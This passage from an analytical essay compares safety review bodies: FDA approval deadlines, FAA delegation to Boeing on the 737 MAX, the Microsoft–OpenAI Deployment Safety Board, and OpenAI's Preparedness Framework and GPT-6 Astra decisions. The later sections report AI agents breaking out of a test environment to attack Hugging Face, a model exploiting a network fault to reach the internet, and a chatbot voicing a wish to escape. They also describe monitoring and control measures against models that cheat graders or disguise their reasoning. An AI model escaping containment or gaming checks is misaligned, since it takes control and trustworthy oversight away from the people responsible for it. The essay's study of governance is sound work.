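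The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said many were also missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio, which divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other, was about 5.3 in the original version and about 3.4 in the corrected one, based on the rounded percentages. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so moving a few drugs from one column to another can change the result considerably.

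The 2012 study used a longer sample and accounted for each drug's novelty, the disease it treated and its maker's experience with the FDA. The odds ratios were 3.27 for new black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. The association remained when Carpenter and colleagues compared the drugs with others approved at the same point in a review before the deadlines existed. This comparison tested whether the association arose because difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. They suspected that reviewers were cutting short the last stage of their work, when they settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks.

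Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had criticised the first study, replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study still contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. Using their own data and controls, they found that the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

Deadlines can also be informal. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at month-ends and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. NBER's summary of their working paper, *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), notes that American surges come before Thanksgiving and Asian ones before the Lunar New Year, a pattern that official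 review periods cannot explain. The economists found no sign that the December drugs were harder to review. They think reviewers want to finish pending work before holidays, and lean towards approval because their superiors can count approvals at once, while side effects take years to appear.

Critics of the drug lag described the opposite bias. Reviewers may well have both, being too cautious when nobody tracks how long a review takes and too hasty in the last few weeks before a target date.

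There is strong evidence that deadlines affect when reviewers decide, but only suggestive evidence, from a small number of drugs, that they make approved drugs less safe. A deadline does not have to push reviewers towards approval, because the FDA can also meet its target by sending an application back. Carpenter and colleagues note that this returns the work to the company and poses much less risk to the agency's reputation. A deadline is safest when sending an application back counts as meeting it.

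### Reviewers on the manufacturer's payroll

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner itself, so for decades it has allowed some of the manufacturers' employees to certify work on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has certified work this way through an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company runs a unit of employees with powers delegated by the FAA.

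For a new design, Boeing first proposes certification plans, which set out the safety rules for each part of the aircraft and how the company will show that the part meets them. The FAA decides which plans to handle itself and which to delegate. Boeing's engineers then do the tests and analysis. For delegated work, other Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check the results and sign on the FAA's behalf. The FAA issues the certificate for the design as a whole.

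The representatives understand the aircraft in detail, see problems early and spare the FAA from duplicating thousands of routine checks. But Boeing pays them and decides their promotions, while the FAA depends on them to report bad news about a product Boeing wants to sell. The FAA can also delegate more as a project proceeds. On the 737 MAX, it had handed 79 of 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

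### The software on the 737 MAX

The MAX was an update of the 737, an airliner from the 1960s. Its engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The fullest public account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the Democratic majority's staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

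Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed the risk that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

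Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. The system activated only when it detected both a steep nose-up angle and an unusually high force on the aircraft, and it could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, after test flights showed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended the system. The new version could activate without the high force and move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees. It relied on a single sensor for the angle of the nose, and could activate repeatedly if that sensor was wrong.

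The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the low-speed version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed, on the understanding that it would operate only in conditions an airline pilot would almost never meet. The FAA did not do a full new safety assessment of the low-speed version, because it did not affect what engineers regarded as the most critical phase of flight.

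Business Jet Traveler, citing the committee's findings, reports that at least one of Boeing's authorised representatives raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings but did not pass them to the FAA. Boeing also had simulator evidence that a pilot might react too slowly. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, but one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten and judged the result catastrophic.

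The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* (Shepardson, 2020) reports that the House committee's majority blamed the 346 deaths on a combination of faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of openness from Boeing's management and poor oversight by the FAA.

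In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to its airline customers, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the following year.

### Delegation after the crashes

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any later changes to them. These include systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. Before delegating work on a new critical design feature, the FAA must review the assumptions behind it, including how quickly pilots will react. The FAA also approves each manufacturer employee who signs on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties.

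These rules address what went wrong on the MAX quite directly, but they cannot fully solve the problem of who pays the reviewers. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still affect unit members' pay and their ranking for layoffs.

Boeing still has its delegated powers, although with tighter limits, and the FAA renewed them for three years in May 2025. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the certified design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of the work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors can therefore compare the aircraft Boeing passes with those they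 check themselves, and the FAA can take the power back without changing the law.

### Once a product is on the market

A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, but an approved drug stays on sale until the agency acts. Under the 1962 amendments, the government must normally give the company notice and the chance of a hearing before it withdraws an approval. It can suspend sales immediately only for an "imminent hazard", and the head of the department must make that decision personally. The amendments also require companies to record and report how patients fare, to help officials notice problems.

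Aircraft also stay in service by default, and the FAA was much more demanding when Boeing needed its permission to return the MAX to service than when the FAA had to order Boeing to stop. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so. It did not let the MAX return until November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event.

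Regulators cannot fully review every small change to an approved product. The FDA sorts drug manufacturing changes by their likely effect. Major changes need approval in advance, moderate ones need notice, and minor ones can go in an annual report. AI developers make comparable changes when they adjust a released model's filters or connect it to new tools. Such a system depends on who decides how large a change is. The Boeing engineers who expanded MCAS knew far more about it than the FAA did, but their employer stood to lose $1 million per aircraft on one order if regulators required simulator training for pilots.

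## The Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

AI developers have also set up their own review bodies without legal backing. An early one was the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly to review new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance. Microsoft apparently faced no penalty.

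### What Microsoft has said about the board

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and supplies the computing power for its models. In return, Microsoft gained the right to use OpenAI's technology in its products, including Bing, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian summary of Forbes reporting.

The main public description of the joint board comes from Microsoft (2023), in a paper it prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit and dated 26 October 2023. The companies established the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulator required them. A review worked roughly as follows:

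1. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product such as Bing.
2. Staff at the two companies wrote up how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Their evidence included adversarial tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes evaluations by outsiders.
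3. The joint board reviewed this material and looked into what the model could do.
4. Microsoft then carried out a separate review of the finished product, where it could add further protections and measure whether they worked.

Microsoft wrote that the companies had put several frontier models, including GPT-4, through this process. In the same paper, it endorsed an international licensing regime for highly capable models.

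The description of the joint board is only a few sentences long. It omits the members' names, how many came from each company, how they voted and whether one company could block a release alone. It also omits the thresholds themselves and any time limit or penalty. Neither company appears to have published these details elsewhere.

According to most news reports, models needed the board's "approval", but Microsoft wrote only that thresholds triggered a "review". The process could therefore have required a review without making its outcome binding. The paper also dates from about a year after the test in India, so the rules may have been less settled in 2022. But even a purely procedural rule would have required a review before the public used the model.

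### The test in India

The first public signs of the test were user complaints. Fortune (2023) found one from 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, about a chatbot called "Sydney". Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. In February 2023 Semafor reported that during the Indian test the chatbot had told a user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered on Microsoft's forum did not seem to know what the users were talking about.

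Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users that month. The chatbot soon told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the search engine.

*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes an interview in which Yusuf Mehdi, who ran Microsoft's consumer marketing, argued for testing new products in public. "You have to get it out and test it with people", he said. A small trial can reveal faults that a laboratory misses, but this one seems to have revealed a fault that Microsoft had not fixed when it launched the product more widely about eleven weeks after the November complaint.

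The complaints do not show which model wrote the replies. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary by the Indian outlet Madhyamam of an investigation in The New Yorker. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the investigation on 6 April 2026, after more than 100 interviews and a review of internal documents.

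In spring 2026, a jury heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's move away from its non-profit origins. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted reliable safety processes in place by the time models became more powerful. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's xAI.

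### Who knew about it

OpenAI's directors learned of the missing clearance by accident. Altman attended a board meeting without mentioning it, and an employee told one of the directors afterwards, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article. The New Yorker identified the director as Tasha McCauley. Neither summary gives the date of the meeting, so it is hard to tell how long the directors went without knowing.

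It is also unclear what Altman knew at the time. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test when it happened, but also that OpenAI had advised against it. Both can be true only if someone below the leadership gave the advice, or if the advice concerned something else. OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft against launching the Bing chatbot as early as it did, and Madhyamam may have confused the two. If Altman knew about the test by the time of the meeting, he kept a breach of the companies' main joint safety process from the people who supervised him; otherwise, he had nothing to disclose.

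At least one OpenAI employee raised the matter with a director, but there is little sign that anyone pursued it. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher at the company, told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

### What Altman said about approvals

Two other allegations concern what Altman told colleagues about the joint board's decisions. The first comes from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found out that it had approved only one.

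If that is right, the joint board did not approve everything submitted to it. It is unclear from the summary whether the board had rejected the other two enhancements or had yet to decide, or whether OpenAI released them anyway. The allegation is therefore stronger evidence that the directors had bad information than that the company ignored the joint board's decisions.

The other allegation involves GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023 as a cheaper, updated version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly kept a message in which Altman wrote that the legal team thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. Windows Central adds that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations", which probably means he denied having given that advice.

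Murati's later sworn testimony fits this reading. In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Harrison Dupré (2026), who covered the deposition in *Under Threat of Perjury*, does not name the model and describes the board as internal to OpenAI, but this was very likely the same episode.

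Even if Altman was wrong about what the lawyers had said, he may have been right that the rule did not require a review. Reviews depended on capability thresholds, and a cheaper version of a model the board had already reviewed might not have reached a new one. Boeing's staff had likewise presented MCAS as part of an existing system. Whoever decides whether a product counts as new can exempt it from review without overriding anyone.

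Altman responded to The New Yorker in a blog post on 11 April 2026. According to AI Directory's summary, he admitted mistakes, including avoiding conflict during his 2023 dispute with OpenAI's directors. He also testified at the trial in May. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have publicly answered the specific claims about the joint board's approvals.

| Claim | How well established |
|---|---|
| The joint board existed and reviewed GPT-4 at some point | Documented by Microsoft |
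| Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India | Denied at first, later confirmed by the company |
| The joint board had not cleared the test | Testified by Campbell, and reported by The Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker |
| OpenAI advised against the test | Reported, but hard to reconcile with the claim that its leadership did not know |
| Altman overstated the approvals for GPT-4 | Reported in Hagey's book, with no known answer from Altman |
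| Altman misreported legal advice about a later model | Testified by Murati, and reportedly contradicted by the lead counsel too |

Microsoft's confirmation is the strongest evidence here because the company had strong reasons to withhold it. Most of the evidence about Altman comes from people who had fallen out with him. Murati collected material about his conduct before the directors dismissed him, although she then supported his return, and Toner and McCauley were among the directors who voted to remove him. Their accounts may still be true, but the minutes of the joint board would be better evidence.

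### Six questions for the joint board

1. What triggered a review? A model had to reach a capability threshold that the two companies had agreed on. A trial on members of the public looks like a first release or a downstream deployment, but a company could argue that a small experiment was neither. The exemption for experimental drugs left a similar gap in American law before 1962.

2. What happened if the joint board was silent? Microsoft has not explained the default rule. In India the test went ahead without a decision.

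3. Who could say no? The reviewers presumably worked for the two companies, both of which stood to gain from a launch. A joint board could still be stricter than an internal one if each company's staff were able to block the other's plans, but it is not known whether they could.

4. Who could override it? There is no published rule. If Murati's account is right, a claim that the lawyers had exempted a model could make an override unnecessary.

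5. What happened if a company skipped the review? No fine, suspension or loss of access has come to light, and Microsoft went on to launch the new Bing.

6. Who could rewrite the rules? Probably the two companies together. Microsoft wrote that it expected the process "to evolve over time".

### A partner that already had the model

No technical barrier stopped Microsoft from running the test. OpenAI developed its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Microsoft's engineers had enough access to put GPT-4 into a search engine. OpenAI could in principle have kept control of access and required a recorded sign-off before each use, but this is difficult when the partner owns the data centres.

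It is unclear whether Microsoft's contractual right to use OpenAI's technology in Bing depended on the joint board's approval. If it did, OpenAI could have treated the test as a breach of contract and seems to have chosen not to. If it did not, Microsoft broke a shared safety procedure but stayed within its commercial rights. The result was the same in both cases, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid a fight with its largest investor, which also supplied its computing power. A penalty clause does little if the company entitled to enforce it depends too heavily on the other party to do so.

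OpenAI's directors were better placed to object than its executives, because their job was to supervise the company rather than to keep the partnership running smoothly. They had no authority over Microsoft, but they could have told Altman to demand an end to the test or to make access to later models conditional on a completed review. They couldn't do either until they knew about the test. Nobody seems to have had a clear duty to report a missed review to them, and the Safety and Security Committee that now oversees OpenAI's releases did not yet exist.

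Prompt notice might not have been enough. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Toner and McCauley, who according to Fortune (2026) told the jury about that decision, lost their board seats. The directors had several complaints, including Altman's personal ownership of a start-up fund that carried OpenAI's name, so the episode does not show what would have happened if they had acted over India alone. But it suggests that directors who punish a popular chief executive may lose their seats while he stays in charge.

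A stronger contract would have relied less on anyone's courage. It could have licensed Microsoft to use a new model in a product only after the joint board recorded its approval, and required the board to send every decision directly to the directors of both companies. Microsoft could still have run the test, since it had the model. But it would have been using GPT-4 without a licence, and OpenAI's directors would have had their own record of what the joint board had approved.

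## OpenAI's internal release review and the Astra decisions

OpenAI also conducts its own safety reviews under the *Preparedness Framework*, which it first published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. Unlike the joint board with Microsoft, this review has detailed public rules, which leave the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. The hardest test of these rules came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then withheld its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

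### High and Critical models

In the 2023 version, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place, according to SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks*. The 2025 version has only two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do before any safeguards. OpenAI judges the safeguards separately, so it can release a model rated High if it considers them sufficient.

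OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model High if the model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a danger with no real precedent.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full process of making a biological threat without human help |
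| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Self-improvement | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
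| OpenAI's duty | Sufficient safeguards before release, and security controls during development | Sufficient safeguards during development too |

For Critical models, OpenAI added that it would "halt further development" until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough. It had no such models in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. The framework's strictest rule was therefore a placeholder, and OpenAI could end the halt by writing the missing standard.

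### From test results to a decision

A review under the 2025 framework has six steps:

1. OpenAI decides whether the model needs a review. Every frontier model that it plans to release externally does, as does a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. A cheaper or updated version needs one only if it is unexpectedly much more capable. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides.
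2. Staff run automated tests and write the Capabilities Report. A score above a preset level suggests that the model has reached a threshold but doesn't settle the matter.
3. The group concludes that the model has reached a threshold, concludes that it has not, or asks for a closer study, such as a trial with human experts.
4. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write the Safeguards Report. It covers how the model could cause severe harm, which protections address each route, how well they work and what risk remains.
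5. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.
6. The company's leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

The first step might have helped with GPT-4 Turbo, since a named group now decides unclear cases. But the leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who often recommends against release may not get a second term. The leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decision.

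OpenAI wrote that the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't delay a release by staying silent either. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible. This is sensible for small problems but discourages the group from asking for a long delay.

OpenAI's leadership could still face consequences for overriding the group. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches. A chief executive who ignored a clear warning would probably have to explain the decision to staff, and the board can reverse it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended removing the leadership's power to override the group.

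### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

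Suppose OpenAI normally allows 10 in 1,000 attempts at misuse to succeed, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model on which 60 succeed. OpenAI could raise its limit to 50 and still be more careful than the rival. It could argue that this adds little risk, because anyone who wants the dangerous ability can already get it from the rival. This argument gets stronger as more people use the rival's model, so the least careful developer can influence everyone else's standard.

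There is a reasonable case for the clause. If a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, strict filters at OpenAI may inconvenience legitimate users without stopping many attackers. Because OpenAI must announce the change, critics also have a chance to object. But other companies' models can affect an ordinary review too, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk they pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not require a public announcement for that part of the review.

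### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers two more kinds of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. Like the older framework, it bars OpenAI from deploying a model until the remaining risk is acceptable.

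Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. It lists four omissions, which are not equally serious:

- There is no rule to halt development. The top level for cybersecurity uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but reaching it does not trigger a halt. This is the most important omission.
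- Most of the rules apply to models that OpenAI has released externally. They apply to internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.
- The Safety Advisory Group has a smaller role. OpenAI takes its recommendations into account "as available and appropriate", although for details of how it makes deployment decisions it refers readers to the older framework.
- OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the critics describe outside testing as a commitment in the older framework. But that commitment was already conditional, since it applied only if OpenAI thought a release warranted such tests and they were available and feasible.

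OpenAI says that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond current law. The newer framework is better in one respect, because OpenAI must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Not For Private Gain is mainly concerned about enforcement, since a breach of the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law. If the older framework lacks the same legal backing, OpenAI can break its promise there to halt development more easily than the weaker promises in the newer one.

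### GPT-6 Astra, step by step

In July 2026, while OpenAI was preparing Astra, the company's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two problems led to a series of pauses, some of which affected reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the 2025 framework required |
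|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused research work in which frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet | No specific pause |
| 7 August | Found that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Extra safeguards for a model likely to reach Critical, but no list of them |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | No specific pause |
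| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | No written test for restarting |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity | A decision on whether the model had reached a threshold |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to a limited group of organisations | Sufficient safeguards, but no written standard for a Critical model |

Some work on Astra continued during the August pauses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some training and testing already met the new requirements by 18 August, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says the paused tasks would resume only once OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems.

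Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that however long it took to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads." This made the requirements binding, at least for the researchers.

OpenAI also introduced continuous monitoring. Automated systems look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to other automated systems for investigation. The target is to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default during training when staff are in doubt, but the leadership can approve a release without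 waiting for its safety advisers.

The new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI did not plan to pass this cost directly to customers. The company accepted the added expense and delayed its own research, but it also decided when to end the delay.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

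On a plain reading of the 2025 framework, OpenAI should have stopped developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. When it designated Astra as Critical, it had not yet added any such safeguards to the framework. Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI had "improvised" the protections, although the framework was supposed to set standards in advance.

OpenAI could argue that the halt applied only once a model reached the threshold, and that the 7 August finding was that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI had new security requirements in place by the time it made the designation on 1 September. It could also argue that the rule required it to specify safeguards but not to publish them in a new framework first. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework in time, which was a forecast rather than a promise.

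Neither defence is unreasonable, but together they leave the rule with little force. OpenAI decides when a model becomes Critical and what counts as specifying adequate safeguards. The halt never begins if OpenAI specifies those safeguards before it formally designates the model Critical.

The critics are only partly right that OpenAI improvised the protections in August. Its suggested safeguards for High models in 2025 already included isolated test environments, restricted internet access, encryption and monitoring. But OpenAI had no written standard for how well these safeguards had to work on a Critical model. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI released Astra because the safeguards had passed or because its leadership was willing to accept the remaining risk.

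OpenAI published a safety overview of Astra that, according to the company's *Safety Systems*, covers the model's Critical cyber abilities, its safeguards and the remaining challenges. OpenAI does not appear to have published a dated record of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which would be more useful than the overview for judging whether the company followed its process.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI said in August that its safety framework no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November 2026. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year but only to "potentially" update it, so the lack of a new version does not by itself break that promise.

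### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Later that month the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures caught up.

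Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president responsible for policy, later explained the decision to British MPs. "We found it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment", he said, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Alignment here means training a model to act as its developers and users intend.

Both faults correspond to safeguards in the 2025 framework. Refusals are one way to stop people misusing a model, and alignment is one way to stop the model causing harm on its own. But the framework sets no minimum standard for either. OpenAI has not said publicly how often GPT-6.1 Astra should have refused, how often it did, or how much more alignment it needed.

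OpenAI has not said who made the decision either. Under the framework, that decision belonged to Altman or someone he had chosen. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release, or the leadership may have acted without a recommendation. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can stop a release, may also have been involved.

Most likely, a broad rule required sufficient safeguards, and executives judged that the model did not have them. The rule gave them a reason to wait, but they could probably have approved the release by judging the safeguards sufficient. Duff Gordon told MPs that the decision showed OpenAI takes safety seriously. It is good evidence that the company did so in September 2026, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing, but weaker evidence of what it would do in a calmer month with a rival about to launch.

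### The dispute over the preparedness team

Even a strict rule depends on people who can test models well and write honest reports. In its original 2023 plan, OpenAI gave this work to a dedicated Preparedness team, and the Safety Advisory Group would review the team's reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

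OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for each subject reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web printed the denial above its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), and acknowledged that it should have sought comment before publication. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

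The two sides seem to agree that different leaders are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether this means the team no longer exists. Constantin argued that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. If all the leaders report to Jain, however, she could still combine their findings.

Under the new structure, specialists who work closely with a research team may find problems sooner, as Boeing's representatives could, but they may also find it harder to criticise that team's work. Outsiders can more easily hold a separate team responsible, because the plan names the team and people notice when it disappears. It would help to know who now combines the separate findings into reports for the Safety Advisory Group, and whether that person needs a research manager's approval to send them.

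### Safety cases for training

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases during reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines cover training models to behave as intended, keeping them inside secure environments and monitoring what they do. Developers would need evidence on each.

For example, developers should remove training tasks that reward a model for cheating. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since the model might learn to disguise it to get a better score. Developers should also use partly trained models to attack their own test environments, to find weaknesses before a stronger model does. They should keep tamper-proof records of what each model did, and an alarm should be able to pause a training run automatically.

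The guidelines also recommend checking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and setting "blocking thresholds" for the results. Presumably, work would stop if a model reached one. A numerical limit would leave less room for argument than the word "sufficient", provided OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, though, not to internal or external deployment. A developer could therefore build a full safety case for training a model and still release it without a safety case for deployment. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practices, so in September they were closer to recommendations than to binding rules.

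### What "may be reviewed" requires

In November OpenAI gave more detail on the safety reviews it requires between research, staff use and public release. At each stage, it evaluates whether its combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. OpenAI trains models without live internet access. Once staff use a model for their work, it may have access to the internet, company messages and internal code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring. IT之家 also describes a "Control Room" that can stop a model's further output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction.

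The new gate before staff use fills a gap in the older framework, which covers internal agents mainly when they are much more capable than earlier ones. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use. The November post appears to accept that recommendation, but it does not remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

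The post is also vague about the group's part in the new reviews. OpenAI writes that its decisions about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group. Taken literally, this wording would let a research team review its own model, conclude that it was ready for staff and move it to the next stage without consulting the group.

A more generous reading is that "may" could mean difficult cases go to the group while routine ones do not. Teams may make hundreds of small decisions during training, and the group can't examine them all. The 2025 framework also still gives the group a role in every covered release, and a blog post probably does not override that. If so, the weak wording matters most for the earlier stages, where the older framework says less.

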